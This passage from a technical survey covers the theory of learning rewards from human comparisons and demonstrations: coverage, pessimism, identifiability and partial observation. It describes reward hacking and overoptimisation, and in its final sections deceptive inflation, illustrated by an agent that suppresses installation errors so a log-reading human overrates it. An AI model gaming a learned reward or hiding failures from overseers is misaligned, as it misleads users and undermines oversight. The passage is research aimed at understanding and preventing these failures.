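Average error does limit regret if policies stay close enough to the training data. Suppose a policy produces every sequence at most K times as often as it appears in the training data. The policy's average error is then at most K times the average error in training. In the example with the rare sequence, K is 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, the full error on that sequence. The argument needs K to be small for the optimised policy, but nobody knows that policy when collecting the data.

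Zhan and colleagues avoid this requirement with a pessimistic algorithm. It fits a reward to the comparisons, keeps every other reward that fits them nearly as well, and scores each policy by the least favourable reward in this set. Because comparisons reveal only differences in return, the algorithm measures each score relative to the average return of a reference distribution of trajectories, such as the training data.

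The algorithm works because the set contains the true reward with high probability. When it does, the chosen policy's true score is at least its worst-case score, which is at least the optimal policy's worst-case score. Regret is therefore at most the gap between the optimal policy's true and worst-case scores. This means the data need to determine only the optimal policy's value, even if they cover other policies poorly. If the data do not cover the optimal policy, the same argument guarantees a result nearly as good as any policy they do cover. The calculation is hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical approximation.

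For a given coverage, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted regret. It also grows as κ², where κ reflects how flat the choice curve becomes at large differences in return. For the logistic curve with β = 1, κ is about 5 if returns have a range of 1 and about 22,000 if they have a range of 10. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical problems may need far less data.

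#### Covering steps and covering trajectories

Learning from comparisons of trajectories requires data with better coverage than learning from observed rewards does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), citing a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues, explains that if the learner observes the reward at every step, it is enough for the data to cover each state and action that the optimal policy uses. Without such coverage, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that generated the data.

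Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of individual steps is not enough when people compare whole trajectories, even if the return is a sum of rewards on steps. For example, an agent might choose left or right at each of two steps, with rewards that may depend on the step. The data contain only the trajectories left-right and right-left, in equal numbers, so each action appears half the time at each step. People are indifferent between the two trajectories, which shows only that choosing left instead of right has the same effect on the return at both steps. If the effect is positive, left-left is the best trajectory, and if it is negative, right-right is. More comparisons between the same two trajectories would not reveal whether the effect is positive or negative.

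Covering whole trajectories can require far more data than covering single steps. If the training policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of ten steps, each action of a deterministic target policy has a probability of 1/2 in the data, but its complete trajectory has a probability of 1/1,024. Zhan and colleagues show that the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data can be as large as the corresponding ratio for steps raised to the power of the horizon. They also show that without restrictions on the form of the return, the amount of data needed must grow with the trajectory ratio. Assumptions about the reward can reduce this amount. For example, if the return is a weighted sum of a few known features, the data need to cover only the relevant differences in features.

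#### Pessimism against the best fit

Choosing the best policy under the best-fitting reward can fail no matter how much data the learner has. Suppose people compare ABC with AAA 10,000 times but compare AAB with AAA only once. With β = 1, they choose AAB with probability 0.44. If they do, the best-fitting return for AAB is as high as the learner allows, and an agent that can take the step number into account will produce AAB, which is worse than ABC by 0.75. The expected regret is therefore about 0.33, and further comparisons of ABC with AAA do not reduce it. A pessimistic learner chooses ABC because a single comparison is also consistent with a very low return for AAB.

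*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a theorem of this kind. It constructs a problem with four actions in which the policy chosen by the best-fitting reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every sample size above one. The regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The fitted reward converges in the directions that the data cover, so the failure comes from relying on it in other directions. The paper suggests that the common practice of penalising a language model's policy for moving away from its starting point during training works partly because it keeps the policy where the data are.

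Later results qualify the case for pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for an offline method that uses its estimates without a pessimistic correction. For a general model of preferences, the number of comparisons the method needs grows as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error doubles the data instead of quadrupling it. The guarantee still depends on how well the dataset covers the policies in question.

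### Policies that exploit the errors

Researchers call it overoptimisation or reward hacking when a policy gains learned reward at the expense of true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes the usual way to measure it, which comes from experiments that Gao and colleagues published in 2022. They optimised a policy against one reward model and scored it with a second model that they did not use in training. The gap between the two scores shows how much the policy relies on peculiarities of the first model. As optimisation continued, the score from the second model rose and then fell. Because the second model is only a stand-in for human judgment, the gap does not measure errors that both models share.

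The survey describes training several reward models and using their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This helps with errors that differ from model to model, such as a lucky win in a single comparison, but not with biases that all the models learn from the data. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) treats these as different problems, using a pessimistic estimate against overoptimisation and separate corrections for mislabelled comparisons and reward models' tendency to favour long answers.

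A more direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the sequences that the optimised policy produces. This is on-policy data collection, which differs from on-policy evaluation because J averages over the policy's own sequences wherever the comparisons came from. If people had compared every pair of possible sequences infinitely often, the learner could compute J for every policy without any data from the policy itself. With finite data, the source of the comparisons determines which errors the learner can find. The survey says that most preference data is off-policy and calls this a major bottleneck.

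In the example of the rare sequence, the optimised policy produces the overvalued sequence in every episode instead of once in a thousand. A few comparisons with ordinary sequences would then reveal the error. After this error is corrected, the agent might switch to another overvalued sequence, so the process may take many rounds.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) builds on this idea to correct a reward that a person has written and an agent may exploit. In one traffic task, rewarding a high average speed can lead vehicles to block the ramps onto a motorway. The method trains a policy on the written reward, collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats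 the process.

When the written reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, the comparison does not show whether the better one should get more reward or the worse one less. The method favours lowering the reward of the worse one, since most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. It also discourages corrections where the written reward already agrees with the rater. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed every alternative tested, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The raters were simulated and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the results do not show how well the corrections would work with the mistakes that human raters make.

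Comparing the optimised policy with a single reference policy may miss errors that neither policy encounters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore describe a version that sometimes compares two other policies instead. It considers the policies that could still be optimal given the data so far and picks the pair whose difference in value is most uncertain. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest asking about the pairs whose differences the existing data cover worst.

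## Demonstrations, and learned rewards in changed environments

A person who demonstrates a task chooses actions instead of judging finished sequences. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes which action the person takes in each state and looks for a reward that would explain these choices. With unlimited demonstrations, the action frequencies converge to the demonstrator's policy in every state the demonstrator keeps visiting. The learner must then determine which rewards would have led to that policy.

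Actions reveal preferences only about things the demonstrator can influence. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which every action leads to a uniformly random next state. One state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but the demonstrator cannot make it more likely, and so behaves as if all rewards were equal. Someone comparing sequences would prefer those that visit the better state, so comparisons would reveal the difference in reward.

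### A perfect demonstrator

A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals very little about the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues point out that the learner can rule out the zero reward by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time, because an action that never appears must then be worse than one that does. But the learner still finds out only which actions are optimal, so it cannot distinguish the true reward from any other reward with the same optimal actions.

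Optimal demonstrators also avoid most of the environment. If they never enter a state, the learner can infer only that entering it would not have been worthwhile, which is consistent with a wide range of rewards there.

### Demonstrators who also value randomness

Theorists usually assume that the demonstrator maximises the discounted sum of rewards plus λ times the entropy of each choice. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is 0 if the action is certain and ln 2, about 0.69, for a coin toss. The best policy for such a person is

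π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Here V(s) is the value of being in s and acting optimally, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Both include the entropy terms. Every action has some probability, and better actions have more, so the demonstrator's mistakes help show how much actions differ in value, as mistakes do in the Boltzmann comparison model.

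Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + λ ln π(a | s). But Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Cao and colleagues combine the two in their Theorem 1. For any observed policy with positive probabilities and any function v on states, exactly one reward on state-action pairs produces that policy with v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected value of v(next state))

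The policy gives no information about v, so one number per state remains free. Counting gives the same answer, since three states and two actions give six rewards, but the policy supplies only three independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1.

In the three-state example with endless episodes, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the demonstrator leaves A with probability 0.72 at each step. In B and C both actions have the same effect, so the demonstrator picks an action at random. The table shows three of the rewards that fit this behaviour perfectly.

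| v(A), v(B), v(C) | Staying in A | Going from A | Any action in B | Any action in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.53, 4.39, 9.39 (true values) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| 2.53, 4.39, 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −1.26 | −0.33 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

In the second row, B is the good state and C is worth nothing. In the last row, the reward is the logarithm of each action's probability, so it describes what the demonstrator does but not why. Cao and colleagues note that many popular algorithms implicitly make a choice like this, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future.

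Changing v is potential shaping with the next state averaged out. Skalse and colleagues allow rewards to depend on the next state, so they find that noisy demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. They prove this for the entropy model and for a demonstrator whose action probabilities depend on the ordinary Q-values.

These results depend on the form of the noise. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes a person choosing between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus and λ = 1, the person takes the better action 88% of the time, and the log-odds of that choice equal the reward difference of 2. With a quadratic penalty instead, the person takes the better action every time, which any reward difference of at least 1 would explain.

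External limits on behaviour cause a similar problem. If a safety rule allows the better action at most 75% of the time, the person will take it exactly that often. A learner that ignores the rule would infer a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, and would underestimate how much the person wants the better action once the rule no longer applies.

### Episodes that end

A fixed horizon can remove the free numbers, because the demonstrator's behaviour changes as the end approaches. The first two rewards in the table fit the same behaviour in endless episodes, but not at horizon 2. With one move left, moving from A to B changes the return by half the difference between their rewards, so the demonstrator moves to B with probability 0.38 if B is worth −1, and 0.82 if B is worth 3.

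Kim and colleagues study environments with deterministic transitions and a single starting state. In their version of the entropy model, the probability of a whole sequence is proportional to e^(return), so the ratio of two sequences' frequencies determines the difference between their returns. Demonstrations are then as informative as comparisons. Whether they determine individual rewards depends on the rank of a matrix of visits, which is like Γ but has a column for each state-action pair. Skalse and colleagues suggest in an appendix that noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons are equally ambiguous whenever the reward cannot depend on the next state, but Kim's example of uniformly random transitions is a counterexample.

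Theorem 4 of Cao and colleagues extends the finite-horizon result to random transitions. It assumes that the reward is the same function of state and action at every step, that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy at each step, and that it knows any final reward. Two conditions are then enough to determine the reward up to a constant:

- Full access: every state can occur at the last decision.
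- Full action-rank: the matrix with a row for each possible sequence of actions, containing the expected discounted visits to each state, has rank equal to the number of states.

At the last decision, the learner already knows the value of what follows, so it can infer the differences in reward between actions in the same state from the demonstrator's choices. This leaves one unknown number per state. Earlier choices give linear equations for these numbers, with the expected visits as coefficients. If the equations have full rank, their solution is unique up to a constant. Given full access, the rank condition is also necessary.

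Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a different environment that also has states A, B and C. From A the agent can move to B or C, from B it must return to A, and from C it must move to B. Every episode starts in A, and γ is 1. They use a horizon of 7, which in their convention means seven decisions, and so seven rewarded states before a final one with a known reward. They select four paths:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
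|---|---|---|---|
| ACBACBA | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ABACBAB | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ABACBAC | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ABABABA | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first and third rows are the same, but the three distinct rows are linearly independent, so the matrix has rank 3. The paths end in A, B and C, so the environment also has full access.

The horizon of 7 comes from a general bound. The environment has cycles of lengths 2 and 3, and the agent can reach any state from A in one step, which gives 2 × 3 + 1. A horizon of 5 is also enough, because the paths ABABA, ABACB and ACBAC end in different states and have independent rows. At horizon 4, full access still holds, but every path visits A exactly twice. Raising the reward of A by 1 and lowering the rewards of B and C by 1 then changes no return, so demonstrations cannot reveal the change.

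The bound requires cycle lengths with no common factor. If C also led straight back to A, the agent would be in A at every even step and in B or C at every odd step. Then no horizon would be long enough to separate the reward of A from the rewards of B and C.

### Linked states

When episodes never end, making the reward depend only on the state can also remove the free numbers. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. They show in Corollary 4 that, with deterministic transitions, noisy demonstrations determine a reward on states up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

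A choice between two next states reveals the difference in their values. If links connect all the states, the learner can add up these differences to find every state's value up to a constant, and Theorem 1 then gives the rewards.

The three-state example fails this test. A and B are linked because both can follow A, but only C can follow B or C, so the agent never chooses between C and another state. This is why rewards of (0, −1, 4) and (0, 3, 0) explain the same behaviour in endless episodes. If the agent could also stay in B, B and C would be linked. A demonstrator with the first rewards would usually move on to C, and one with the second would usually stay in B.

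With random transitions, the result also requires each state to have as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. Otherwise the links may be useless. For instance, with only one action, every state might lead to every other, but the demonstrator would never make a choice.

Demonstrations also provide a partial test of the assumption that rewards depend only on states. In an environment with more than two actions, or one where several states offer the same choice of next states, this assumption implies certain relationships between the demonstrator's choices. If the choices violate these relationships, the demonstrator must care about something else, such as the actions themselves.

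### When the environment changes

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. In the two-sequence environment, where the agent moves from A to B or C and the episode ends, let γ again be 0.5 and the true rewards of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2. A learner that infers rewards of 1, −1 and 0 instead will predict every return correctly. It will also predict a noisy demonstrator's behaviour correctly, since with λ = 1 both sets of rewards give the demonstrator a 0.62 probability of choosing C.

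Now let the agent stay in A as well.

| Sequence | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AC | 1 | 1 |
| AA (newly possible) | 0 | 1.5 |

With the learned reward, the agent stays in A and gets a true return of 0, although going to C would have given it 1. More demonstrations in the original environment would not have helped.

The two sets of rewards differ by potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the best policies under any transition probabilities, but their result concerns rewards on transitions, and the learner here assigns rewards to states. With a potential of 2 in B and C and 0 in A, shaping adds 1 for moving from A to B or C but nothing for staying in A. A reward that depends only on the current state must be the same in both cases, so the learner adds 1 to the reward of A itself, and an agent that stays there collects it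 twice. If the learner had added the shaping terms to the transitions instead, the learned return of AA would be 0, and the agent would still go to C.

Rewards on transitions have a different problem, redistribution. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any data that redistribution leaves unchanged, including demonstrations. If an action's transition probabilities in some state differ between the old and new environments, then for any number, some reward that fits the data perfectly gives the action that expected reward in the new environment.

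For example, suppose an action leads to B or C with probability 1/2 each, and the true rewards for arriving there are 1 and 2. Demonstrations can reveal at most the average, 1.5. Learned rewards of 494 for B and −491 for C would have the same average. If the probability of reaching B rises to 0.6, the true expected reward of the action becomes 1.4, but the learned rewards give 0.6 × 494 − 0.4 × 491 = 100. The general proof likewise solves two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. When the environment changes only slightly, a large error requires extreme rewards, so limits on the rewards make the theorem much less alarming. If both rewards had to lie between 0 and 3, the learned expectation could only be between 1.2 and 1.8.

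Comparisons of sequences largely avoid this problem because they can reveal redistribution. If episodes are endless, a reward on transitions that fits the comparisons should still lead to the right policy in a new environment, provided that γ is the same and the agent encounters no new transitions.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach a more hopeful conclusion than Skalse and colleagues because they put rewards on state-action pairs, which makes redistribution impossible. In their Theorem 4.12, a learned reward transfers if every reward that fits the demonstrations gives the same best policy in all environments with similar transition probabilities, whatever safety limits apply. They prove this happens if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. If the reward can be any function of state and action, demonstrations from one environment with at least two states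 are never enough, because they leave one number per state undetermined. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, one environment may be enough, and they give a rank test to check whether it is.

| Reward depends on | What noisy demonstrations in one endless environment leave open | Effect in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| State | A constant, if all states are linked and transitions are deterministic | Harmless |
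| State and action | One number per state | Can change the best policy |
| State, action and next state | Potential shaping | Harmless if γ stays the same |
| State, action and next state | Redistribution over next states | Can change the best policy |

Choosing a convenient type of reward cannot solve the problem alone. Suppose a person presses a lever only because it usually opens a door. A learner that uses rewards on state-action pairs will learn a reward for pressing the lever itself. If someone then disconnects the lever, the agent will keep pressing it. The theorem for state-action rewards does not cover this case, because it assumes that the person's reward for pressing the lever would stay the same after the change.

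Theorem 4.12 also sets a strict standard, since it requires exactly the same policy. Suppose that in the example above, an attempt to reach C now leaves the agent in A 10% of the time. An agent that values randomness as much as the demonstrator does should try for C with probability 0.60. With the learned reward it does so with probability 0.63, so its policy is only slightly wrong. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024), a later paper on finite data, gives a condition under which a reward learned from a single demonstrator leads to nearly optimal behaviour after small changes in the environment.

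### Two environments or two discount factors

Demonstrations in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity. In the example, suppose that the learner also watches someone with the same rewards choose between staying in A and going to C. This person goes to C with probability 0.73 under the true rewards, but the probability would be 0.38 under the learned rewards of 1, −1 and 0, so the learner can reject them. The learner can infer from the first environment that C is better than B by 1, and from the second that C is better than A by 2, which determines the rewards up to a constant.

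Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues gives a general condition for two demonstrators who share a reward but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each policy is consistent with a family of changes to the reward, and the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant if the families share only constant changes. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a computable test. For n states, a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1. They also prove that the condition is necessary.

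Two discount factors can be enough even if the environment stays the same. In the endless three-state example, reaching B with γ = 0.5 is worth 3 in discounted reward under both reward sets, 0, −1, 4 and 0, 3, 0. With γ = 0.8 it is worth −1 + 0.8 × 4/0.2 = 15 under the first set and still 3 under the second, so a more patient demonstrator would reveal which is right. This works only if the reward depends on the state alone. If it may also depend on the action, the rewards for staying in A, leaving A, being in B and being in C have three unknown differences between them, but the two demonstrators' choices in A give only two equations. Rolland and colleagues show that, for such rewards, a second discount factor helps under exactly the condition that would let a single demonstrator reveal a reward on states.

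Some rewards cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments in which some variable, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A person may greatly prefer sunny days, but their behaviour won't show this preference if they can't affect the weather. An agent that also can't affect the weather doesn't need to know about the preference. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits two demonstrators leads to the best policy in a particular third environment even if the reward remains ambiguous.

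Passing the rank test is not enough when data is finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper gives an example with two states, one worth 1 and the other 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state slightly raises the chance of moving to the worse state. The two environments pass the rank test however slight this effect is. But the demonstrators behave almost randomly in both, so a reward with the opposite sign fits their behaviour nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the better state, leaving earns more under the reversed reward.

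They propose measuring how different two environments are by the principal angles between their families of undetectable changes. These angles generalise the angle between two lines. The rank test shows only whether the families overlap in more than the constants. A small angle means that some wrong reward almost fits both demonstrators. If the angles are large enough and the demonstrations are accurate enough, the learned reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour under any transition probabilities.

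A learner that can choose where to request demonstrations can look for the most informative environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or position, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then calculates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward, and uses this to request a demonstration in the environment that would add most to what the learner already knows.

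After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method matched the alternatives' performance with up to five times fewer demonstrations. The guarantee also covers new environments, but if they depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, some error remains however many rounds are run. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is. If the learner assumes the wrong noise level, the bound includes an extra error.

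### Demonstrators who are still learning

The results so far assume that the demonstrator's policy comes from a fixed rule. But people often demonstrate things they are still learning to do, or choose among things they have not tried yet. A new user of a film service may sample many genres before settling on thrillers, and a reward learner that treats the early choices as stable preferences will misjudge the user's taste.

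Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer from such a person's actions. They first assume only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss compared with the best policy falls to zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by copying the last action the person took in each state, but cannot generally learn how good the other actions are. As with the perfect demonstrator, someone who always picks the first option might value only that option, or might value all of them equally.

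The observer can learn more if the person chooses noisily according to estimates that gradually approach the truth. In a single-state problem, the observer can count how often the person takes each action and convert the logarithms of these frequencies into rewards. Early mistakes distort the counts, but their share of the data shrinks as more choices are observed. If the total error in the person's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, so its average error tends to zero. The observer needs to know the person's noise level, and the bound on its error becomes weak if the person rarely takes some actions.

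In problems with several states, the same method recovers the value of each action only if the observer knows the sum of the action values in each state. These sums determine the one number per state that Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 leaves undetermined. Without them, the observer would know how the actions in each state compare but not how good the states are, and could not predict what the person would want in a different environment.

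Watching a demonstrator who is still learning can also have advantages. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) notes that experts may visit only a small part of the environment, so the observer has no idea what to do elsewhere. In experiments in several domains, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found that learning demonstrators could be more informative than those with a fixed policy, because their behaviour distinguished between rewards that a fixed policy could not. Assuming their policy was fixed made the inferred rewards worse. Modelling them as learners gave good results in most cases, even when the observer had the wrong parameters for how they learned.

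## When the human sees only part of the state

So far, the model has assumed that people see every state of the sequences they compare. Real raters often see much less. An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the user's sight, and few raters have time to read a log with thousands of lines, so they compare what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues study the rewards learned from such comparisons, first when the learning algorithm is built on the false assumption that people saw everything, and then when it has an exact model of what they saw and believed.

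### Learning from appearances

In this version of the model, the agent still sees the full state, but each state s shows the human only an observation O(s), and different states may look the same. From a sequence of observations, the human forms a belief, which gives a probability to each possible state sequence. The belief matrix **B** (in bold to distinguish it from state B) has a row for each observation sequence and a column for each possible state sequence, and every row sums to 1. Multiplying **B** by the list of returns G gives the return that the human expects behind each observation sequence. The human then follows the Boltzmann comparison model with these expected returns in place of the true ones:

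P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β × ((**B**G)(o) − (**B**G)(o′)))

The beliefs may come from careful use of Bayes' rule or from guesswork, since the main results hold for any probabilities.

Suppose that the human in the three-state example cannot tell A from B, and let X stand for the view of either. At horizon 2, AAA and AAB both look like XXX, and ABC looks like XXC. On seeing XXX, the human believes with probability 0.8 that the agent stayed in A throughout. The belief matrix is:

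| Observed | AAA | AAB | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXX | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| XXC | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The true returns are 0, −0.25 and 0.5, so the human expects a return of −0.05 when they see XXX and 0.5 when they see XXC. With β = 1, they prefer XXC with probability 0.63.

A learner that assumes full observation converts these choices into returns in the usual way. It therefore infers, up to a constant, the apparent return

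G_obs(sequence) = (**B**G)(observations of that sequence)

Here G_obs is −0.05 for AAA, −0.05 for AAB and 0.5 for ABC. Training then maximises the average of G_obs over the sequences that the policy produces:

J_obs(π) = sum over all sequences of P^π(sequence) × G_obs(sequence)

J_obs measures how good a policy looks to the human, while J measures how good it is. In this example the difference does no harm, because going at once is best under both.

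This derivation needs each state to produce a single fixed observation. If observations are random, the learner sees choice probabilities averaged over several views of the same sequence, and the log-odds of those averaged probabilities differ from the average of the log-odds. The learner must also be able to assign any return to any sequence, because G_obs need not be a sum of rewards on states. At horizon 3, with the same belief of 0.8 that an agent that never shows C stayed throughout, the apparent returns of AAAA, AAAB, AABC and ABCC are −0.025, −0.025, 0.25 and 1. The gap between AABC and ABCC is about 2.7 times the gap between AAAB and AABC, but with γ = 0.5 any reward on states would make it exactly twice as large. A learner that checks this ratio can detect that one of its assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

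### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The human overestimates a sequence if G_obs is above G and underestimates it if G_obs is below G. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error separately over the sequences a policy produces, and use the averages to define two faults. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference, here a truly optimal policy π*.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if the human overestimates it more than π* and it has a higher J_obs than π*.
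- A policy shows overjustification if the human underestimates it less than π* but it has a lower J than π*.

The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The advisor ends up better informed, but the loss of planning time outweighs that benefit. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions, so "deceptive" describes the effect on the human and the incentive behind it.

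Their Theorem 4.5 assumes fixed observations. It states that a policy that is optimal under J_obs but not under J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is optimal under J but not under J_obs.

The proof is short. For a single sequence, at least one of the two errors is zero and the other equals the distance between G_obs and G. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

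J_obs(π) − J(π) = average overestimation − average underestimation

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so its J_obs − J is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than π*. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is called overjustification.

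*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality. The selected policy's advantage from evaluation errors must be at least as large as its loss in true return. A policy whose true return is 2 lower than that of π* can look optimal only if the errors favour it by at least 2.

The theorem gives the form a failure must take, but not how often failures happen. A policy that the human misjudges can still be good. In one of Lang and colleagues' small examples, ordinary learning selects the optimal action even though the human overestimates it. In another, the best action looks the same to the human as a terrible one, so ordinary learning selects a poor action that is better than it looks.

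### Hidden errors and unwanted logs

The main examples concern an agent that installs software while the human reads only the log. In the first, the agent installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 to the return and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and subtracts a further r, because the human dislikes hidden failures. There is no discounting.

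If CUDA does not appear in the log, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The human's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. The table shows the scores of three policies for r = 1 in two situations.

| After installing the drivers | J, 50% chance of success | J_obs, suspicion 0.5 | J, 10% chance of success | J_obs, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
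| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first situation, the agent should install CUDA and log errors, but ordinary reward learning teaches it to hide them. This is deceptive inflation because the human overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 on average. Hiding looks better than logging whenever the human's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 0.83 here.

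In the second situation, installing CUDA is so likely to fail that the agent should stop. But a suspicious human takes a log that doesn't mention CUDA as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts the installation and logs the error that probably results, which proves that it is hiding nothing. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the true score from 1 to −2.5.

The second problem remains however suspicious the human is. If the chance of success is below a third but not zero, the agent should stop, but hiding errors always looks better to the human. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while hiding errors leaves it only when the installation fails and otherwise shows a success.

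The second example has the opposite default. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work, whose installer normally reports only errors. Silence can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. A verbose setting also reports success, but the human dislikes the long output. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for verbose output, the default setting has a true score of 3, verbose installation 2.5 and stopping after Python 1. If the human believes with probability 0.9 that silence means success, stopping has an apparent score of 5.5 and looks best, because the human thinks NumPy was probably installed and the agent doesn't risk a visible failure. If the probability is 0.1, verbose installation looks best. The default setting never looks best, because a successful installation leaves the same log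 as stopping and a failed one shows an error.

People cannot always prevent such failures by answering differently. Lang and colleagues give an example in which no pattern of answers makes ordinary learning select the best action. People can recognise one outcome, but two others look alike to them. The best action usually leads to the better of the two look-alikes, but occasionally to the recognisable outcome. If people prefer the recognisable outcome, the agent will aim for it. If they prefer what the look-alikes show, the agent will choose the action that always leads to a look-alike, but that action leads to the worse one.

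The true return in these examples also ends with the episode. *RLHS* (2025) points out that this leaves out what users later do because of their false beliefs. A user who thinks that CUDA is working may plan a week's work around it, and J does not include the harm from finding out later that it isn't.

### A human who knows the policy

J_obs equals J if the human knows the agent's policy and the environment exactly and applies Bayes' rule without error. The human then assigns each observation the average true return of the sequences that produce it under that policy. Averaging over all observations gives J, the policy's average true return, so any errors the human makes on single episodes cancel.

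For example, the coin-toss policy in the three-state example produces AAA and AAB equally often, so the correct belief in AAA after seeing XXX is 0.5. The expected return behind XXX is then −0.125, and J_obs is 0.5 × (−0.125) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1875, which equals the true score. With the belief of 0.8, J_obs would be 0.225.

A belief of 0.8 would be correct for an agent that leaves A with probability 0.2 at each step. But training changes the policy, and no single belief is correct for every policy the learner might consider. Similarly, how the human should interpret a silent log depends on whether the agent hides errors or stops. Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for the human to know the policy exactly, and note that a human who did could estimate the policy's score without watching anything.

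### What comparisons reveal when the learner knows the beliefs

A better-informed learner could take the human's limited view into account. Suppose it knows β and the belief matrix **B**. From the choice probabilities, it can infer the differences between the entries of **B**G. Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues describes what this reveals about G. Another return function G̃ fits all the feedback if and only if

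G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both of two sets. The first is the kernel of **B**, which contains every function on sequences whose expected value is zero behind every observation. The second is the image of the return matrix Γ, which contains every return function that some reward on states can produce. The overlap of the two sets is the ambiguity of the return.

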